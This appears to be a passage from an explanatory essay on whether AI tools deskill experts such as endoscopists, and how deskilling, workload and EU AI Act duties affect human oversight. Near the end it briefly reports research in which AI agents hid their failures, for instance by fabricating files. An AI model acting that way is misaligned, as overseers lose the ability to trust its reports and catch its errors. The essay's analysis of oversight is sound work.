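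The forecast depends heavily on this one figure. If the curve is extended at 0.02 per week, doctors who started with an ADR of 28.4% and handed over everything would have an unaided ADR of about 10% after a year and 1% after three years. Doctors who kept practising would do better in the model, but how much better depends on α, which can't be estimated from the colonoscopy data. The Japanese doctors, who also kept practising, showed no such decline.

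The predicted irreversibility comes mostly from the assumption that learning is slow when H is low. In the model, the speed of learning depends on a person's current skill and practice, not her past skill, so a former expert relearns no faster than a beginner at the same level. But Tatel's research on skill loss found that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it.

The model also has a tipping point. In its simulations, people hand over more work as AI's ability, K, exceeds their own, and as others around them do the same. Average skill falls from 0.59 when K is 0.85 to 0.16 when K is 0.90. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI systems' scores on four professional tests by experts' scores, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. But that ratio doesn't mean GPT-4 could do 86% of an expert's job, and the researchers treat these values as upper bounds. They describe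 the threshold as a hypothesis from the model rather than an established fact. Their largest dataset covers school mathematics scores and internet use in 15 countries, so it can't show how experts respond to AI.

At least one later paper, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), cites the model. The paper proposes a theory of how people surrender their autonomy to AI, and a reader who comes across the threshold there may not realise that the medical part of the model is based on the same 19 endoscopists.

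Jolakoski and colleagues start from different assumptions. They model general reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge, and allow AI to strengthen or weaken each. Depending on the values they choose, the model produces a smooth decline, a sudden loss of stability or repeated cycles. They describe irreversible decline as a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

Margondai and colleagues, who discuss the Polish study under the heading "A Contested First Signal", treat the danger to unaided skill as unresolved. The evidence supports that view better than it supports a fitted rate of forgetting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes research on AI and critical thinking as "nascent", but it gives the Polish fall as 6% instead of six percentage points. A forecaster using that figure would assume less than a third of the relative loss that Park and colleagues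 used, although both figures come from the same result.

### European law on human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
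- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system also has a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure overseers' unaided performance or to schedule practice without AI. A regulator could decide that "necessary competence" includes keeping a skill up to date, but a hospital might think a qualification from years ago is enough. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, organisations have a separate duty to support AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of how to use AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

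Inspectors will also find it hard to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. Overseers can know about the bias without resisting it, so a training certificate would be poor evidence that they do either.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and Cuatrecasas' legal summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same dates for the duties of organisations that use AI. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, which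 describes amendments that the European Parliament adopted in March 2026, places medical devices in the later group. European hospitals therefore have about 20 months to record how well their doctors work without AI before the duties begin. Like the accounting firm, they would have no baseline without that record.

### A hundred lesions that an AI misses

A rough calculation can compare the effects of deskilling and automation bias on oversight. Suppose an AI system misses 100 lesions. At the rates in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, a reader working alone would find about 71 of them, and a reader falsely reassured by the software would find about 39.

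If the reader working alone had lost 21% of her skill, the same relative fall as in Poland, she would find about 56 lesions (71 × 0.79). False reassurance would then account for 32 missed lesions and deskilling for 15. If AI caused only one or two points of the six-point fall in Poland, deskilling would account for about 2.5 to 5.

A reader with weakened skills who looks at the image before seeing the AI's marks would then catch more of the missed lesions than a fully skilled reader who sees the marks from the start. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar practice called pre-commitment, in which people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This wouldn't restore lost skills, but it could improve oversight whether or not people have lost any.

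The calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a loss in finding adenomas during colonoscopy with results from a small experiment on reading mammograms. The Polish figure is also a share of patients rather than of lesions. If we count lesions instead, the loss could be about a third, as estimated earlier, which would reduce 71 to about 47.

The combined effect may also differ from the sum of the two. If deskilling reduced the number of lesions the falsely reassured reader finds by the same proportion, she would find about 31. But deskilling might have little further effect on a reader who already looks only where the software points.

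### Oversight can change without any change in skill

Skill is only one of the things that determine how many errors people correct. A simple way to break the number down is

errors corrected = errors made × share reviewed × share noticed × share acted on

Deskilling mainly reduces the share of AI errors that reviewers notice. Staffing and time affect how much they review, and authority affects whether they act on what they find. The figures below are invented and show what happens to 100 AI errors in four situations.

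| Situation | Reviewed | Noticed | Acted on | Errors corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 80% | 70% | 90% | 50 |
| Skill falls by 21% | 80% | 55% | 90% | 40 |
| Skill unchanged, but staff can review only half as much | 40% | 70% | 90% | 25 |
| Skill falls by 21%, but staff review everything | 100% | 55% | 90% | 50 |

Oversight capacity falls most in the third row, where nobody has lost any skill, and holds up in the last row despite deskilling. So even a forecaster who knew exactly how much skill people would lose couldn't predict it without also knowing the workload and staffing.

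Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons to expect pressure on overseers' time and attention. AI agents produce plans, messages and records of their actions faster than people can read them, and ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. The person giving approval also usually wants the work finished, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating oversight from roles that benefit when the output is approved. They also warn that developers train AI systems partly on users' approval. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may reinforce that kind of output, which would make errors harder to notice even for someone whose skill is intact.

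The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort.

The systems that people oversee are also becoming more capable. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued for three years, the tasks would be about 35 times longer. A person who now reviews an hour's worth of work at a time would have to review most of a working week's worth, or rely on summaries and automatic checks.

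Better systems may also make fewer mistakes, so weaker oversight needn't mean more harm. If an AI makes 1,000 errors and people correct half of them, 500 remain. If its successor makes 200 errors and people correct only a quarter, 150 remain. This is reassuring only if the remaining errors are no more serious than before. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for instance by fabricating files, and overseers are least likely to find errors of that kind.

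### Whether to act on weak evidence

One reason for precaution is that good evidence will come slowly. A trial long enough to detect a small loss of skill in experienced doctors would take years, and hospitals may depend on AI by then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lead to ineffective or harmful policies, while waiting may leave society vulnerable. A loss of skill could also stay hidden for as long as the AI works well. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are already introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment.

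One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues give two replies, but neither settles it. The first is that agents take actions instead of just returning results for people to evaluate. This is reasonable, but it concerns workload more than skill. The second is that evidence of harm is growing, for which they rely on people's own reports and a study that measured brain activity while 54 people wrote essays. Margondai and colleagues treat that study as suggestive at most, partly because another paper has criticised its analysis.

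Regular practice with the AI switched off would also lead doctors to miss adenomas in some patients. In the American Veterans trial, having detection software raised a facility's adenoma detection rate (ADR) by about 4.9 percentage points. If doctors there switched it off for a fifth of their colonoscopies, overall ADR would fall by 0.2 × 4.9, or about one percentage point, and they would find an adenoma in about ten fewer patients per thousand.

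To make up for this, unaided practice would have to prevent a loss of about 1.2 points (0.98/0.8) in the four-fifths of colonoscopies that doctors do with the software on. No study has shown that it would. Switching the software off for only 5% of colonoscopies would reduce the break-even figure to about 0.26 points, though so little practice might preserve less skill. Where the software brings no benefit, as in many observational studies, patients would lose nothing when it is off.

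It is also unclear how much practice experts need. Park and colleagues recommend doing 20% of tasks without AI, which they say preserves 92% more skill than their baseline. In their simulation, though, average skill rises only from 0.159 to 0.305, so people still lose about 70% of the maximum. They write in their introduction that the policy preserves "the majority" of human capability, but in the simulation this takes 40% practice. They assume that people are 20% less productive on AI-free days, so one such day a week would reduce output by about 4%. None of these figures comes from a workplace that tried the policy.

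Compulsory practice may also be unpopular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people often delegate work to AI for convenience, so making them work without it goes against their incentives and gives up some of its benefits.

Testing doctors on recorded cases seems a better first step than AI-off days, because no patient goes without the software. It takes staff time but provides the measurements that are now missing. van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing doctors' performance with and without AI as two separate indicators. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, by Colin Greengrass, also proposes periodic tests without AI. Greengrass wants to keep records of doctors' day-to-day reasoning with AI out of performance reviews, because doctors who expect to be judged may hide their doubts. His central hypothesis, that doctors who do more of the thinking while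 using AI will later perform better without it, is still untested.

Organisations can test oversight more directly by planting known errors in an AI's output and counting how many of them reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a signal that someone needs a break, a different task or retraining, though they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. The results would be too noisy to judge individuals. If someone catches 70% of errors on average, the standard error from 20 planted errors is about 10 percentage points. Pooling results from 50 people with 20 errors each reduces it to about 1.4 points before allowing for clustering, which is precise enough to detect a large decline across a department.

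The evidence justifies easy measures that would help even if deskilling is rare, such as recording people's unaided performance, asking for their own view before they see the AI's, and testing whether they catch planted errors. The evidence is too weak to justify withholding a tool that demonstrably helps patients.

### Forecasts the evidence does and doesn't allow

Many forecasts about deskilling and oversight have a more modest version that the evidence supports.

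| Forecast that goes too far | Forecast that the evidence allows |
| --- | --- |
| AI will make experienced doctors a fifth worse within three months | Doctors who use detection software for part of their work will probably lose little or no unaided skill in a few months, though a fall of one or two points in ADR is possible |
| Experts who lose skill to AI won't recover it | Experts who stop doing a task for years will often struggle when they have to do it again, but will probably relearn it faster than they first learned it |
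| Human skill will collapse once AI reaches a certain level | Skills that people stop practising will tend to fade, at rates that differ between tasks |
| One day a week without AI will keep experts skilled | Regular practice will slow the loss of skill, but nobody knows how much practice experts need |
| Deskilling will make human oversight fail | People will miss more of an AI's errors when its output reassures them or they have too little time, and deskilling may add to this |
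| Oversight will hold up because nobody has proved that AI deskills experts | Oversight could weaken even if experts keep all their skills |

Forecasters could make these predictions easier to test by naming a measure, a group of people and a date. For example, they could predict that radiologists at a given group of hospitals will catch a smaller share of planted AI errors in 2028 than in 2026, on equally difficult cases and with the same time per case. Almost any result could seem to confirm a vaguer forecast, such as "human oversight will degrade". To learn whether deskilling caused any decline, the hospitals would also need to test the radiologists with the AI off and include a concurrent control group.
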